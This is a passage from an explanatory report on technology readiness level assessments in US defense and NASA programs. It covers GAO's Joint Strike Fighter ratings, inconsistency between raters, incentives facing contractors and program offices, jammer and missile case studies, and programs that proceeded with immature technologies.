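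The program office had identified eight critical technologies, which GAO described as follows.

| Critical technology | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Prognostics and health management | Find faults and predict when parts will need maintenance |
| Integrated flight propulsion control | Coordinate the engine with the flight controls, especially for short takeoffs and vertical landings |
| Subsystems | Provide electrical power, fuel, hydraulics, landing gear and other basic functions |
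| Integrated support system | Simplify supply and maintenance, including the upkeep of stealth features |
| Integrated core processor | Use commercial processors for radar, communications and other functions |
| Radar | Combine communication, navigation, identification and electronic warfare functions |
| Manufacturing | Build the aircraft with more automation and less labor |
| Mission systems integration | Merge data from several sensors for the pilot |

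GAO first collected ratings for a report in May 2000. Its auditors visited each company and, with program officials present, asked the managers of each technology to score it. The program office then supplied its own scores for the eight technologies and the levels it expected them to reach by April 2001, when full development was due to begin.

GAO applied a standard from the Air Force Research Laboratory, which considered TRL 7 an acceptable risk for starting full development. For this aircraft, TRL 7 meant that a prototype of the right size, weight and configuration had worked in an environment similar to the planned fighter's. The program office expected all eight technologies to fall short, with six below TRL 6 and two at about TRL 6. GAO published the scores without linking them to particular technologies, to protect the competition between the companies.

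The department postponed the start of full development by six months, to October 2001, but the projected readiness levels stayed the same. GAO's auditors returned that year and found that the contractors had essentially completed, or would complete by October, the work they had originally planned to finish by April.

Both companies had flown important electronics on converted commercial aircraft, but the equipment was not always the size and weight that the fighter needed. They had built other components to the correct size and weight but tested them only on the ground. Neither kind of test shows that a component will work when installed in a crowded fighter and flown. For example, equipment that stays cool in a roomy airliner may overheat in a tight compartment.

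Even within a single technology, the radar, the contractors had advanced one or more components considerably while others lagged. GAO would accept TRL 7 only after the contractors had built all the components to the right size and weight, joined them as in the final design, and flown them.

GAO recommended delaying full development until the technologies were mature. If the department chose to go ahead, GAO wanted it either to leave immature technologies out of the aircraft or to pay for the work needed to mature them by the critical design review, when engineers settle the detailed design.

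The department agreed only in part. It cited its own independent readiness assessment, which had found the program ready for full development, and said a risk management program would continue to track technical problems. It also argued that its assessment tools, management checklists known as the Willoughby Templates, were equivalent to TRLs. New department rules allowed an equivalent method to be used instead of TRLs if a senior official approved it.

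GAO replied that the templates could help manage known risks, but that the department hadn't used them to identify risks. It had found on earlier programs that officials relying on risk plans and engineering judgment rarely rated an unknown as unacceptable, because they planned to resolve it later. GAO preferred TRLs because they record what engineers have already demonstrated, which leaves less room for optimism. It also noted that many of the technologies were still in the laboratory.

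GAO had the stronger case on maturity. Its figures came from the program office, and six of the eight technologies missed even the TRL 6 threshold that the department uses today. In the department's favor, both companies had flown at least 20 hours in aircraft capable of short takeoffs and vertical landings, which GAO thought should satisfy a condition that Congress had set for starting full development.

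The weakest part of GAO's evidence was its broad categories. "Subsystems" ranged from wiring to landing gear, so a single score could hide large differences between components. "Manufacturing" was a set of factory methods, which specialists now rate on a separate scale. Because GAO withheld the names attached to the scores, readers couldn't tell whether the lowest scores were for a specific technology, such as the core processor, or for one of these broad categories.

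### Research on consistency

NASA has studied its own TRL ratings several times. In 2010 and 2011, a review panel for planetary science recommended a more consistent and accurate way of assigning TRLs. NASA staff surveyed all of the agency's centers in 2012 and 2013. In 2014 and 2015, a working group set up by the offices of the Chief Engineer and the Chief Technologist examined TRL definitions and practices.

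Beauchamp and Frerking wrote that technologists overestimated readiness, while flight projects were too cautious. Ratings also varied between NASA centers, and the boards that review mission proposals applied different standards from one competition to the next. Optimism therefore explains only part of the inconsistency, because some raters were too cautious. The summary did not say how many people were surveyed or how large the differences were.

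In 2011, NASA's Earth science division noticed significant inconsistencies between the ratings that instrument teams gave their own technologies. In the 2013 review that Leete and colleagues described, the division asked the teams behind 14 instruments, intended for three satellite missions, to rate their technologies in a common workbook. A panel with members from three NASA centers met each team, questioned the ratings and recommended changes. The instruments ranged from TRL 4 to TRL 7.

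Some of the oddest ratings were for software. One team gave simple, commonplace flight software the lowest level of any part of its system because nobody had started writing it. Another team gave a low level to software for processing data on the ground, which would not be needed until much later. The reviewers advised that this shouldn't lower the instrument's rating.

In the Earth science review, each team rated its own instrument and the panel then discussed that rating with the team, so the two judgments were not independent. The review was not designed to measure agreement between them. Leete and colleagues kept the results for individual missions confidential and did not report how often the panel disagreed with a team or by how many levels.

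Evidence from outside NASA comes mainly from interviews. Olechowski and colleagues interviewed people in 19 roles connected with seven organizations: NASA, Raytheon, BP, Bombardier, John Deere, Alstom and Google. They also examined company and industry guidelines, and sorted the problems they found into 15 groups. Two of these, subjective assessors and an imprecise scale, concerned the validity of the ratings.

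A manager at John Deere told researchers that whoever favors a technology inevitably rates it higher than everyone else does. A BP executive doubted that three colleagues on the same project would give all its equipment the same levels. These accounts are credible because they come from experienced users in very different industries. But the sample was small, seven of the 19 roles were connected with BP, and the researchers were looking for difficulties. The interviews can't show how common or large the disagreements are.

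None of these studies measured how often independent raters agreed when given the same evidence. Three qualified engineers could test the BP executive's doubt by separately rating the same 50 components and comparing their ratings.

Such a study would need to allow for agreement by chance. Suppose two assessors each decide whether 100 technologies have reached TRL 6. Each passes 80 of them, and the two reach the same decision on 80. That looks impressive, but assessors who passed 80 percent at random would agree on about 68 (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic for this purpose, divides the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible:

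κ = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.38

A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance. In this invented case, the assessors agree much less than the raw figure suggests. Without real measurements of this kind, the research supports the claim that ratings vary between assessors, but not an estimate of how much they vary.

Even experienced organizations may not keep the records that such a study would require. The Air Force Research Laboratory supplied the standard that GAO applied to the Joint Strike Fighter. Two decades later, *Technology Maturity Assessment Process Recommendations Version 1.0* (Thompson, Frankford and colleagues, 2022), a report from the laboratory's Sensors Directorate, found that the laboratory had no systematic way to assess its own technologies and no documented verification of its assessments.

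### TRL calculators

Some agencies have tried to make ratings more consistent with TRL calculators, which are usually spreadsheets. The user answers questions about a technology, and the spreadsheet converts the answers into a level. Leete and colleagues reviewed several of these tools and saw two advantages: assessors ask the same questions about every technology, and they can repeat the process later.

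In the group's own assessment of 14 instruments, the workbook had separate questions for components, assemblies and whole systems. A team could claim a level only if it answered yes to every question for that level. Developers had trouble following the questions consistently, and reviewers tended to rely on memory because turning back to the questions during meetings was awkward. The group concluded that the questions were helpful but did not inspire confidence in the resulting level.

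A calculator gives every assessor the same questions, but each answer still depends on judgment. The two assessors of the Mars landing system would give different answers to "Has a prototype worked in a relevant environment?" Once someone enters "yes", the result no longer shows the reasons for doubt. Two people can also agree on every answer because they share a mistaken assumption, so repeatable ratings aren't necessarily accurate.

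Leete and colleagues kept the spreadsheet but replaced its questions with separate ratings for several kinds of evidence, including the realism of the test article, the test environment, the performance achieved and the supporting documents. The lowest rating becomes the technology's level, and a large text box beside it holds the justification. If a prototype earned a 6 for realism and performance but only a 5 for its test environment, a reviewer could see at once that the test environment was limiting its level.

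NASA's later guide returned to using questions but added more conditions. As Beauchamp and Frerking explained, the developer and the customer first agree on the requirements and the environment. The assessors then need a positive answer to every question, supported by objective evidence. If someone examines that evidence, this addresses the most serious objection to calculators, that people can simply check boxes. But it also loses much of the speed that makes a calculator attractive.

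### How long a rating stays valid

A rating older than the one to six months that GAO's experts allowed can be too high or too low. If engineers are actively developing the technology, it may have matured enough since then to deserve a higher level.

An old rating can also be too high. Designers may change the requirements or choose a mission harsher than the assessors' reference mission. Leete and colleagues warned that suppliers may lose key staff, move their facilities or stop production, and that some space components are so hard to make that almost any change could cause a previously reliable one to fail. Assessors sometimes lower a rating after looking at the evidence again, as they did with a technology for a weather satellite.

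The experts' range is a rule of thumb, and a fixed expiry date would suit some technologies badly. A rating may stay valid for years if the component doesn't change, but a new requirement can invalidate it immediately. It is more practical to check for changes shortly before the decision. GAO did this for the Joint Strike Fighter, whose scores were more than a year old when the department prepared to start full development. In 2001, GAO's auditors went back to the contractors and compared their progress with the earlier plans before reusing the scores.

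## Who gives the rating: contractors, program offices and independent teams

The two assessors of the Mars landing system disagreed even though neither had anything to gain from the answer. In real programs, the people who rate a technology often have a large stake in the result. A rating can come from the contractor that builds the technology, the program office that buys it, or a team of experts from outside the program. The groups that know a technology best are usually the ones a low rating would hurt most.

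### What each rater knows and stands to gain

| Rater | Knows best | Relies on others for | Gains from a high rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor | The design, the failed tests and the work remaining | The government's requirements and planned conditions of use | A better chance of winning the contract |
| Program office | The requirements, the schedule and any rival designs | The contractors' test data | Funding and approval to proceed |
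| Independent team | Similar technologies and how to test them | Documents from the program office and contractors | Usually little |

GAO's 2020 guide describes optimism as "pervasive in acquisition programs". A program wins money and support partly by promising performance that existing equipment can't provide. If that performance depends on a new component, a low rating for the component casts doubt on the promise. GAO warns that program managers may therefore accept immature technology and the greater risk it brings.

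Contractors' managers may be especially optimistic before the government awards a contract, according to GAO. A company that reports TRL 5 while its rival reports TRL 6 may lose the work, even if the rival only read the definition more generously. Once a company has the contract, it has less to lose by admitting that a component needs more work, particularly if the government is paying its costs.

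Managers can be too optimistic about a technology without being dishonest. GAO notes that they may believe the lessons of past programs will help them, and so may not look closely at certain technologies. The experts it consulted said many managers and developers assume they can deliver advanced upgrades on a tight budget, even though they have no evidence that the technology will work in use. These are the opinions of experienced people, supported by case studies, but GAO did not measure how much optimism raises a typical rating.

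Managers and companies also have reasons to want accurate ratings. A program manager who accepts an immature component has to deal with the delay if it fails, and GAO's experts thought that assessments could protect managers from being pressed into accepting one. A company that spends its own money on research wants to know which projects are failing. At Raytheon's space and airborne division, researchers rate their own projects, then technical experts and business leaders review the ratings. The company can speed up, slow down or end a project as a result. Inflating these ratings would waste Raytheon's own money, though the company might win a contract by inflating a rating in a bid.

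Independent experts have less at stake, but the program manager or another decision maker usually recruits them, and the program manager supplies the documents they examine. A narrow specialty may have too few qualified people without ties to the program. Outsiders are also less likely to notice a problem that nobody wrote down, such as a test that succeeded only after a technician adjusted the equipment.

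### The M-SHORAD Increment 3 missile

The Army's Maneuver Short Range Air Defense Increment 3 (M-SHORAD Increment 3) program aims to replace the Stinger anti-aircraft missile with one that is more lethal and has a longer range. Raytheon and Lockheed Martin are each building and testing a prototype on the middle tier pathway. The Army plans to choose one of them after an operational assessment in the summer of 2027, so the two companies are competing to be chosen, a situation that GAO associates with optimism.

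The program office assessed all the critical technologies itself and rated some of them lower than the contractors had. GAO described the disagreement in its July 2026 annual assessment. Program officials told GAO that they could not say definitively why the ratings differed, but suggested that the contractors might have interpreted technology maturity "in less restrictive terms than the program office".

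That explanation is plausible, since experienced assessors often read the definitions differently, but incentives could also have affected the ratings. When a definition allows two readings, a company competing for a production contract has a reason to prefer the more generous one, and its engineers may believe that reading is correct. The two sides may also have used different evidence or rated the technologies at different times.

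The size of the disagreement is unclear. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon continues to 'struggle' with key weapons development timelines* noted that GAO did not elaborate on it. GAO's two pages on the program don't give the levels, identify the technologies, or show whether both companies gave higher ratings. They also don't mention any technology that the program office rated higher than a contractor did. If the disagreement came only from random differences in interpretation, the program office would probably have rated some technologies higher, given a long enough list.

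The program office's lower ratings deserve some weight. The office also benefits from appearing ready, so it had little obvious reason to understate the missile's maturity, although a low rating can help justify a request for more development money. The office was independent of the contractors but not of the program, so its assessment was the buyer's check on the sellers. Its information on other matters was incomplete because one contractor did not report regular cost and software data.

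The program office reported that none of the critical technologies was fully mature. GAO's guide describes a technology as fully mature when it has been demonstrated as part of an integrated system in an operational environment, which requires at least TRL 7. Officials expected all the technologies to mature fully by the fourth quarter of fiscal year 2028, two quarters after the planned start of production. GAO warned that advancing even one level can take several years and becomes harder as a technology approaches maturity.

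An error of one level could therefore greatly affect the schedule. If officials had relied on the contractors' ratings, they might have planned too little time for the remaining work. But technology isn't the program's only source of delay. In 2025, the Army received less money than it had requested and postponed one contractor's technology demonstration by three months, which delayed the start of developmental testing by three months.

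### The mid-band jammer

The Next Generation Jammer will replace equipment that the Navy has used since the early 1970s. Each type of jammer pod covers a different range of radio frequencies. The Navy began with the mid-band pod, which Raytheon is developing for the EA-18G Growler aircraft.

The mid-band assessment is an example of independent rating. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Technology Readiness of the Navy's Next Generation Jammer Program* (2018) traces it from the first plan to the final decision. The Naval Air Systems Command, which buys the Navy's aircraft and their equipment, began planning the assessment in June 2014. It formed a team of 20 experts from the Office of Naval Research, the Naval Research Laboratory and its own headquarters.

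The experts selected seven critical technologies from the contractor's breakdown of the pod into 26 elements. One was the power generation system, which uses the air flowing past the aircraft to spin a turbine and had to produce enough power in widely varying airflow. The other six were parts of the antenna arrays, which transmit the jamming signals. The arrays used new semiconductor materials and had to meet strict limits on size, weight and power consumption.

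The experts then helped plan the tests, using conditions from the pod's performance specification. In June 2015 engineers ran a prototype generator in a wind tunnel that simulated the required speeds and altitudes. They checked that it could control its turbine's speed and generate the required power. In July and August they tested the antenna arrays in a chamber, where the arrays had to transmit at the required power while connected to a representative cooling system.

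A separate team of six experts, set up by the Defense Department's research and engineering office, reviewed the list and the test results in November 2015. It concluded that all seven technologies had worked in a relevant environment. The program passed Milestone B in April 2016.

The inspector general's staff later examined all 26 elements and agreed that the other 19 were already mature because they reused proven materials, equipment or software. The staff also compared the test conditions with the specification and reviewed the results. In March 2018 the inspector general concluded that the Navy had planned and performed the assessment adequately and made no recommendations.

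The Office of Naval Research and the Naval Research Laboratory had representatives on both teams, so the two were not completely separate. The inspector general was further removed from the program but reviewed it after Milestone B, when the Navy had already committed to full development. Even so, unlike in the Columbia assessment, the experts explained why they chose each critical technology, and outside reviewers checked the decisions to leave technologies out as well as the ratings.

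GAO's later description of the same program sounds much less favorable. C4ISRNET's *Watchdog discovers problems with Navy jammer* (2020) reports that, in its annual assessment, GAO found the Navy had not yet fully demonstrated critical technologies in the mid-band pod. GAO also reported problems with the stability of the design, software and cybersecurity.

Both findings could be correct because the two offices asked different questions. The inspector general checked whether the Navy had properly shown that the technologies met the TRL 6 standard for Milestone B, while GAO looks for full maturity. In its 2017 annual assessment, GAO had warned that four programs would carry unwanted risk into later phases, partly because they had not fully matured their technologies before starting system development.

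The mid-band tests fell between those two standards. Engineers had tested the generator in a wind tunnel and the antennas in a separate chamber. Those tests could support TRL 6 for each technology, but they couldn't show how the generator and antennas would perform together in a finished pod on a Growler. GAO was also writing more than four years after the tests, when engineers were working on the design of the whole pod.

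Later tests found problems that the seven ratings had not been meant to measure. Defense Daily's *DOT&E* reported on the fiscal year 2021 review by the office of the Pentagon's chief weapons tester (DOT&E). The office said the pod faced significant challenges in showing that it was effective and suitable for operational use. It was also concerned that the Navy lacked validated digital models to supplement the flight tests.

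Reliability was still a problem in fiscal year 2024. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Weapons Tester Says Next-Gen Jammer Issues Now Software Related* reported that the remaining problems were mainly in software, though the testing office thought the Navy had made "substantial progress". Some of the pod's software had been among the 19 elements judged mature because other weapons had already used it. But the later faults may have been in newly written software, so they don't show that the experts chose the wrong critical technologies.

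The pod did reach production. The Navy scheduled the decision on full-rate production for September 2025, four months later than GAO had reported the year before. Officials said the delay came mainly from the time needed to finish operational testing and had little effect on the program. By then the contractor was delivering pods on time. The 2015 assessment therefore seems to have been right that the technologies could work, but it did not help predict how reliable the finished pod would be or how long testing would take.

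Other parts of the Navy Department did much less checking. The inspector general's report summarizes a December 2016 Naval Audit Service review of 41 programs, worth about $17.1 billion, at Marine Corps Systems Command and a related office. The auditors found that officials had done no readiness assessment on 13 of the programs and had kept too few supporting records on 27. Officials also did not consistently form independent panels to judge maturity. The review did not cover programs in the largest acquisition category.

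### The low-band jammer

The Navy used a quicker method for the low-band pod. The two competing companies rated their own designs, and an independent Navy team then checked them in 2019. The Navy said the process had the rigor and discipline of a full readiness assessment.

The method made good use of both sides. The companies could break their designs into individual elements and explain their tests, and the Navy team could question their conclusions with no stake in either bid. But the team depended heavily on information from companies that wanted the next contract. It could spot an unsupported rating more easily than evidence a company had left out.

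The Navy concluded that the technology was "available to support fielding" the pod. According to GAO's 2026 assessment, the planned middle tier program then spent almost four years resolving protests over the contract award. The protests had little to do with the ratings. The Navy terminated the original contract, reopened discussions with both companies and awarded a new contract.

Full development began only in August 2024, on the Defense Department's conventional acquisition pathway. By then the Navy had moved some of the program's money to higher priorities. The program had planned to deliver operational prototypes as its first usable pods. It now expects delays of up to ten years unless it gets more funding.

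The estimated development cost rose by nearly 50 percent between GAO's 2025 and 2026 assessments. The program attributed the increase to inflation, higher material costs and earlier estimates that had left out some work. The omitted work included maturing the technologies further, improving reliability and building pods that represent the production version. The program will need another development contract for that work before it can start production.

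The team's 2019 ratings may have been right, even though the need for further maturing makes its conclusion look optimistic. The team reviewed prototypes for a program that expected to deliver a small number of pods quickly, while the current program has to prepare for regular production. A technology can deserve TRL 6 as a prototype and still need years of work before production. Because of the protests and funding cuts, we also can't tell how the pod would have fared under the original plan.

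### Separating random error from bias

Raters with a stake in the result are an obvious explanation for ratings that are too high, but raters can also make honest mistakes. To see what happens if those mistakes are random, suppose a system has ten critical technologies, all truly at TRL 6. Assessors have an 80 percent chance of rating each one correctly, a 10 percent chance of rating it one level too low, and a 10 percent chance of rating it one level too high. The mistakes are independent.

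The average of the ten ratings will tend to be close to 6 because the mistakes cancel out. The lowest rating behaves differently. It stays at 6 or above only if the assessors avoid rating any technology too low, which has a probability of 0.9 for each one:

P(lowest rating is below 6) = 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

The group therefore has about a 65 percent chance of getting TRL 5, although every technology is actually at TRL 6. It would get TRL 7 only if all ten ratings were too high, which has a probability of 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. Over many such systems, the lowest rating would average about 5.35.

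The size of this effect depends on all ten technologies being at the same level. If one is at TRL 5 and the other nine are at TRL 7, the weakest technology determines the group's rating, since a mistake of one level can't take any of the others below 6. The group then has a 10 percent chance of being rated too high and the same chance of being rated too low.

Random mistakes still don't favor overstatement in that case. The group's rating can never be higher than the rating given to its weakest technology. If the assessors rate that technology correctly on average, the group's rating will on average be correct or too low. This assumes that the list is complete, that mistakes in both directions are equally likely and equally large, and that it makes sense to average levels as if they were evenly spaced.

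If ratings are systematically too high, at least one of those assumptions is probably wrong. The program office may have left the weakest technology off the list. The assessors may share a lenient definition of a relevant environment, which would raise many ratings together. Or someone may have an incentive to raise them. A person who wants the group to pass only needs to inflate the ratings that fall below the threshold.

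Shared mistakes can also make one system's readiness rating too high, even if they don't tend to make ratings too high or too low across many systems. If the assessors in the first example make the same mistake on all ten technologies, the chance that the group rating is too high rises from one in ten billion to 10 percent.

Competition can produce overstatement even if every company is honest. Suppose two companies each offer one technology that is truly at TRL 6, and their ratings have the same random errors as before. If the government always chooses the higher rating, the winner's rating will be too high 19 percent of the time (1 − 0.9²) and too low only 1 percent of the time, when both ratings are too low. A pattern of inflated ratings among winning bids is therefore not enough to show that the companies exaggerated.

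The available audits can't show how often each of these causes operates. Auditors tend to look for ratings that are too high, because those can lead to expensive commitments, and have less reason to investigate cautious ones. In a fairer test, the contractor, the program office and the independent team would each record their ratings for every technology before discussing them. If contractors rated higher much more often than lower, random error would be unlikely to explain the difference, but a consistently lenient reading of the definitions still could.

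### The case for self-assessment

Self-assessment takes few enough resources to repeat often. The independent assessment of the mid-band jammer took about 17 months from planning to final review, including the tests, and used two teams with a total of 26 positions. Few programs could do that every time an engineer finishes a prototype. GAO calls regular self-assessment a best practice for technology and program managers.

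Engineers on the project also know things that outsiders may take weeks to learn, such as which test was difficult to repeat and which supplier is struggling. In a self-assessment they can act on that knowledge immediately, for example by starting work on a backup component. GAO recommends self-assessments for finding gaps in maturity, measuring progress and deciding whether a technology is ready for a formal assessment. For these purposes, a rough rating this month may be more useful than a carefully reviewed one next year.

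The purpose of a self-assessment affects how far others can trust it. Engineers who inflate a rating they use to plan next month's tests mainly mislead themselves. But if the same rating decides whether their project survives, they have a reason to resolve every doubt in the project's favor. Even a manager who keeps the ratings private at first may feel pressure to match them to an optimistic figure the program has already given its sponsors.

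GAO therefore doesn't consider self-assessment sufficient for major commitments, such as the start of full product development. For those decisions, it wants the full process, including an independent team. The extra cost is easier to justify because an error could commit the government to spending billions of dollars on a design that depends on an immature component.

Earlier self-assessments can still reduce the cost of the formal one. If a program has assessed its technologies regularly and kept the evidence, GAO suggests that reviewers might be able to validate that work instead of starting again. This would preserve much of the engineers' detailed knowledge but leave the final judgment to someone else. Most of the Marine Corps programs in the 2016 audit could not have used this approach, because 27 of the 41 lacked enough records to check.

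## Defense programs that proceeded with immature technologies

An accurate assessment protects a program only if officials act on it. In the programs described here, the low ratings were generally available, but development went ahead anyway. Officials who proceed despite a correct low rating accept a risk that would have been hidden from them if the component had been left off the list or rated too high on weak evidence.

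Officials can sometimes reasonably decide that a weapon is worth the risk of relying on immature technology. GAO's guide says that readiness assessments do not eliminate technology risk, but that a good one gives officials a basis for discussing it realistically. Auditors object mainly when officials accept the risk but keep a schedule and budget that assume the technology will mature as planned.

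### How a low rating gets past a decision point

If the standard for maturity is lenient, a program can proceed with a less mature technology without an exception, and its records will show that the technology passed. For example, the Columbia submarine's electric drive, at TRL 6, would have met the Defense Department's standard but not GAO's.

In 2017, the department waived the demonstration requirement for the Columbia's stern area system. The law at the time allowed the official in charge to do this after finding that the department could not otherwise meet critical national security objectives, and it required the official to explain the waiver to Congress. A waiver leaves a clearer record than a lenient pass mark because it identifies the shortfall and the person who accepted it. The 2024 rewrite of the law made the demonstration only a factor to consider, so a program that falls short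 no longer appears to need this waiver.

Officials can also approve a program on the promise that engineers will mature the technology later, as the department did with the Joint Strike Fighter. The promise usually comes with a plan with tests and deadlines. But the rest of the design proceeds at the same time, and if the unfinished component turns out heavier or hotter than expected, engineers have to redo the parts around it. Officials also find the promise harder to enforce over time, because by the deadline the program has spent much of its money, and canceling it would mean writing that off.

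Some programs use the middle tier pathway, which has no minimum TRL for entry, so they can start with a technology at TRL 3 without a waiver.

### TRL 6 or TRL 7

GAO and the Department of Defense have disagreed for more than two decades about how mature a technology must be before full development. The department requires TRL 6, while GAO wants TRL 7 except for satellites.

The choice can change the number of immature technologies considerably. If *N(T)* is the number of critical technologies below level *T*, then:

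N(7) − N(6) = the number of technologies at exactly TRL 6

In the earlier hypothetical system, with technologies at levels 8, 7, 7, 6, 6 and 4, the department would count one immature technology and GAO would count three. The difference is larger for the Crusader howitzer. Based on a single set of ratings projected for April 2003, ten of its 16 critical technologies would have been immature by GAO's standard and two by the department's.

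The two counts are likely to differ most at Milestone B. A program manager who needs TRL 6 for approval has little reason to pay for a TRL 7 test beforehand, so many technologies will reach the milestone at exactly TRL 6.

GAO bases its preference partly on studies of successful companies. It found that these companies include a technology in a new product only if it will be mature, for example at TRL 7, by the time product development begins. They also test complete prototypes with users in real conditions before they finalize the design. This is good evidence that the practice is feasible in business, but the Navy can't give up missile submarines as easily as a company can drop a product whose technology isn't ready.

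TRL 7 can also be expensive to reach. Engineers can fly a new radar on an existing aircraft, but a full test of a submarine's propulsor may require much of the submarine. GAO makes an exception for satellites, which pose a similar difficulty, and the same reasoning could apply to some ships. GAO's standard is more convincing for components that engineers can test on existing equipment.

Neither count measures how much the immaturity matters. A program with six technologies at TRL 6 gets a worse figure under GAO's standard than a program with one at TRL 4, but the technology at TRL 4 may be much further from working, and the system may depend on it completely.

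### Future Combat Systems

The Army began full development of Future Combat Systems, a planned family of ground vehicles, drones, robots and sensors joined by one information network, in 2003. The vehicles would carry less armor than existing tanks, and their crews would rely on the network to find the enemy first. In March 2008, GAO reported that 42 of the program's 44 critical technologies were still immature after five years of development and about $12 billion in spending.

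By its own standard, GAO counted technologies below TRL 7 as immature, while the Army was working toward TRL 6. The 42 technologies in GAO's count could therefore include many that had reached TRL 6 and met the Army's standard.

The Army's standard, TRL 6, addresses only part of the criticism. The department now expects technologies to reach that level before full development starts, and the Army was still working toward it years after that point. The program began on the promise that its technologies would mature later, so engineers were designing the vehicles while others were still developing the equipment those vehicles needed.

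Defense Secretary Robert Gates announced in April 2009 that he would cancel the vehicles. He argued that their design, which relied on information to make up for lighter armor, did not reflect the lessons of close combat in Iraq and Afghanistan. The program was also very expensive, its requirements kept changing, and the Army depended on a contractor to manage much of the work.

Immature technology probably made Gates's objection harder to answer, because the Army could not point to a proven network that would protect lightly armored crews. But roadside bombs would have been a reason to oppose light vehicles even if every component had been at TRL 7. The Army had also canceled its Comanche helicopter, which started with immature technologies, but its needs had changed in that case too. Cancellation alone is therefore poor evidence of how immature technology affects a program.

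### The NPOESS weather satellites

The National Polar-orbiting Operational Environmental Satellite System (NPOESS) was meant to replace separate military and civilian weather satellites with a single set. The Defense Department, NASA and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration ran it together. When development began in 2002, only one of its 14 critical technologies was mature, according to GAO.

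Officials accepted a program whose technologies mostly had low readiness ratings, and a later assessment found that at least one of those ratings was too high. Someone who knowingly accepts a component at TRL 5 may therefore be accepting one at TRL 4.

The link between immature technology and program trouble is more direct in NPOESS than in Future Combat Systems. Engineers had serious difficulty developing the main NPOESS imaging sensor, which contributed to large cost increases and delays. Weak supervision of the contractors also contributed, and the three agencies disagreed about priorities. A mature sensor would not have resolved those disagreements. The White House ended the joint program in 2010 and divided the work between the civilian and military sides.

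### The middle tier pathway

Future Combat Systems and NPOESS started under the department's conventional rules. Congress created the middle tier pathway in 2015 for programs that could move faster. Its rapid prototyping programs build prototypes that can demonstrate a new capability, and its rapid fielding programs put systems into production using proven technology.

The Department of Defense's *DOD Instruction 5000.80* (2019) governs the middle-tier acquisition pathway. According to GAO, the policy reserves the pathway for capabilities mature enough to prototype or field within five years and excludes programs that are mainly developing technology. But as ExecutiveGov's *DoD Releases Middle-Tier Acquisition Guidance* reported, the instruction also says that programs may use the pathway "to accelerate capability maturation" before moving to another one. GAO calls the language imprecise,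 and a manager with a component at TRL 4 can cite that sentence to justify using the pathway even though an auditor can cite the exclusion to object.

GAO's 2025 assessment and its 2026 successor give several counts of middle tier programs, each based on a different group.

| Finding | Programs counted | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| 18 of 40 entered with immature technologies | Costly programs that entered from 2018 to 2025 | TRL 6 counts as immature, except for satellites |
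| Seven of eight still had immature technologies in 2026 | Apparently the programs GAO had tracked since entry and that were still on the pathway | Omits most of the 23 current programs |
| None of seven was ready for production or fielding when it ended | Former programs that had started with low maturity, reviewed in 2025 | No comparison with mature programs |
| 11 named no critical technologies at the start | Prototyping and fielding programs begun since 2018 | Maturity at entry unknown |
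| One of four fully moved into production | Programs that entered as rapid fielding efforts since 2018 | Very small group |

The figure of 18 in 40, or 45 percent, depends partly on GAO's stricter threshold. A program whose least mature technology was at TRL 6 would count as immature even though it could meet the department's standard for full development. But the threshold probably doesn't explain most of the result, because GAO found that the programs it reviewed generally started with critical technologies around TRL 5 or lower, and some were at TRL 3 or 4.

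GAO says in one passage that the 18 programs entered with "multiple" immature technologies, but in another it says only that they entered with immature technologies. The difference matters because a program with one immature technology is in a much better position than a program with five.

The 45 percent figure may be too low because 11 programs named no critical technologies. If all 11 are among the 40 and none is among the 18, then only 29 programs had identified technologies to assess, and 62 percent of those programs had immature ones. One of the 11 was the XM30, an Army infantry combat vehicle. The Army placed it on the pathway in 2018 but did not identify its critical technologies until seven years later, and then found several of them immature. The pathway had let the program skip selecting critical technologies, so during those seven years officials had no low ratings to accept or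 reject.

The "seven of eight" figure doesn't cover every middle tier program. GAO was reviewing 23 current programs, and it reports the figure beside a chart that follows selected programs from their start. The eight appear to come from that selected group, which would make a high share of immature technologies less surprising. The chart also represents each program by its least mature technology, so it doesn't show how many of a program's other technologies are immature.

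The groups probably overlap, so adding the counts together would be wrong. They also cover mainly the most expensive programs. Scanlon (2026), in *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, put the total number of middle tier efforts at roughly 110. Many of the smaller ones may use simpler technology, and we can't tell from GAO's figures how they are doing.

### Why several immature technologies are worse than one

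A program that needs every one of its technologies has to wait for the slowest. Suppose a missile needs five immature technologies, and each has an 80 percent chance of maturing within five years, independently of the others. The chance that all five are ready in time is:

0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33

The program will probably be late even though each technology will probably be on time. If designers can leave two of the five technologies for a later version, the chance of finishing on time rises to 0.8³, or about 51 percent.

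GAO recommends this approach, which it calls an "off-ramp". Companies that develop products quickly start with a minimum viable product, the smallest set of capabilities that customers would find useful, and add the rest in later versions. Of the 23 middle tier programs in the 2026 assessment, 14 told GAO they did not intend to develop a minimum viable product.

Some systems are hard to divide this way. The Air Force told GAO that its B-52 bomber engine replacement program needs all flight-critical systems to work from the start. An aircraft can't fly with a partly finished engine installation while engineers prepare the next version.

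### Did immaturity cause the delays?

Military Times' *Pentagon’s top new weapons programs are 12 years behind schedule* (2026) quotes Shelby Oakley, the GAO director responsible for the assessment, on the use of the pathway to mature technologies. "This is why we are not seeing capabilities fielded any faster," she said. (The headline mistakes the average time that major programs take to deliver a capability for a delay of that length.)

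GAO names two programs with immature technologies, Conventional Prompt Strike and the Hypersonic Attack Cruise Missile, that have postponed leaving the pathway by at least a year. Both are developing hypersonic weapons, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound. Their delays fit Oakley's explanation, but hypersonic weapons would be hard to develop under any rules.

GAO contrasts such programs with the F-15EX fighter, which entered the pathway with its critical technologies at TRL 7 or higher and reached full-rate production within five years. The comparison favors mature technology, but the F-15EX is a new version of an aircraft the Air Force has flown since the 1970s. It also entered as a rapid fielding program, so its goal was to produce aircraft rather than try out a new idea. A fairer comparison would match programs of similar difficulty that began at different TRLs.

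Technical problems were only one cause of the delays in the B-52 engine program. GAO counts 14 years from the program's start on the middle tier pathway to its expected first capability. The engines are commercial models adapted for military use, but tests showed that air flowed into them unevenly, and engineers had to redesign the inlet. Officials blamed the inlet problem for much of a nearly two-year delay in starting full development. They also cited a slow choice of engine supplier and limited funding, which helped delay a major design review by three years. By October 2025 the program had demonstrated its technical maturity, according to GAO, but full development was waiting for a study of whether the Air Force could afford it.

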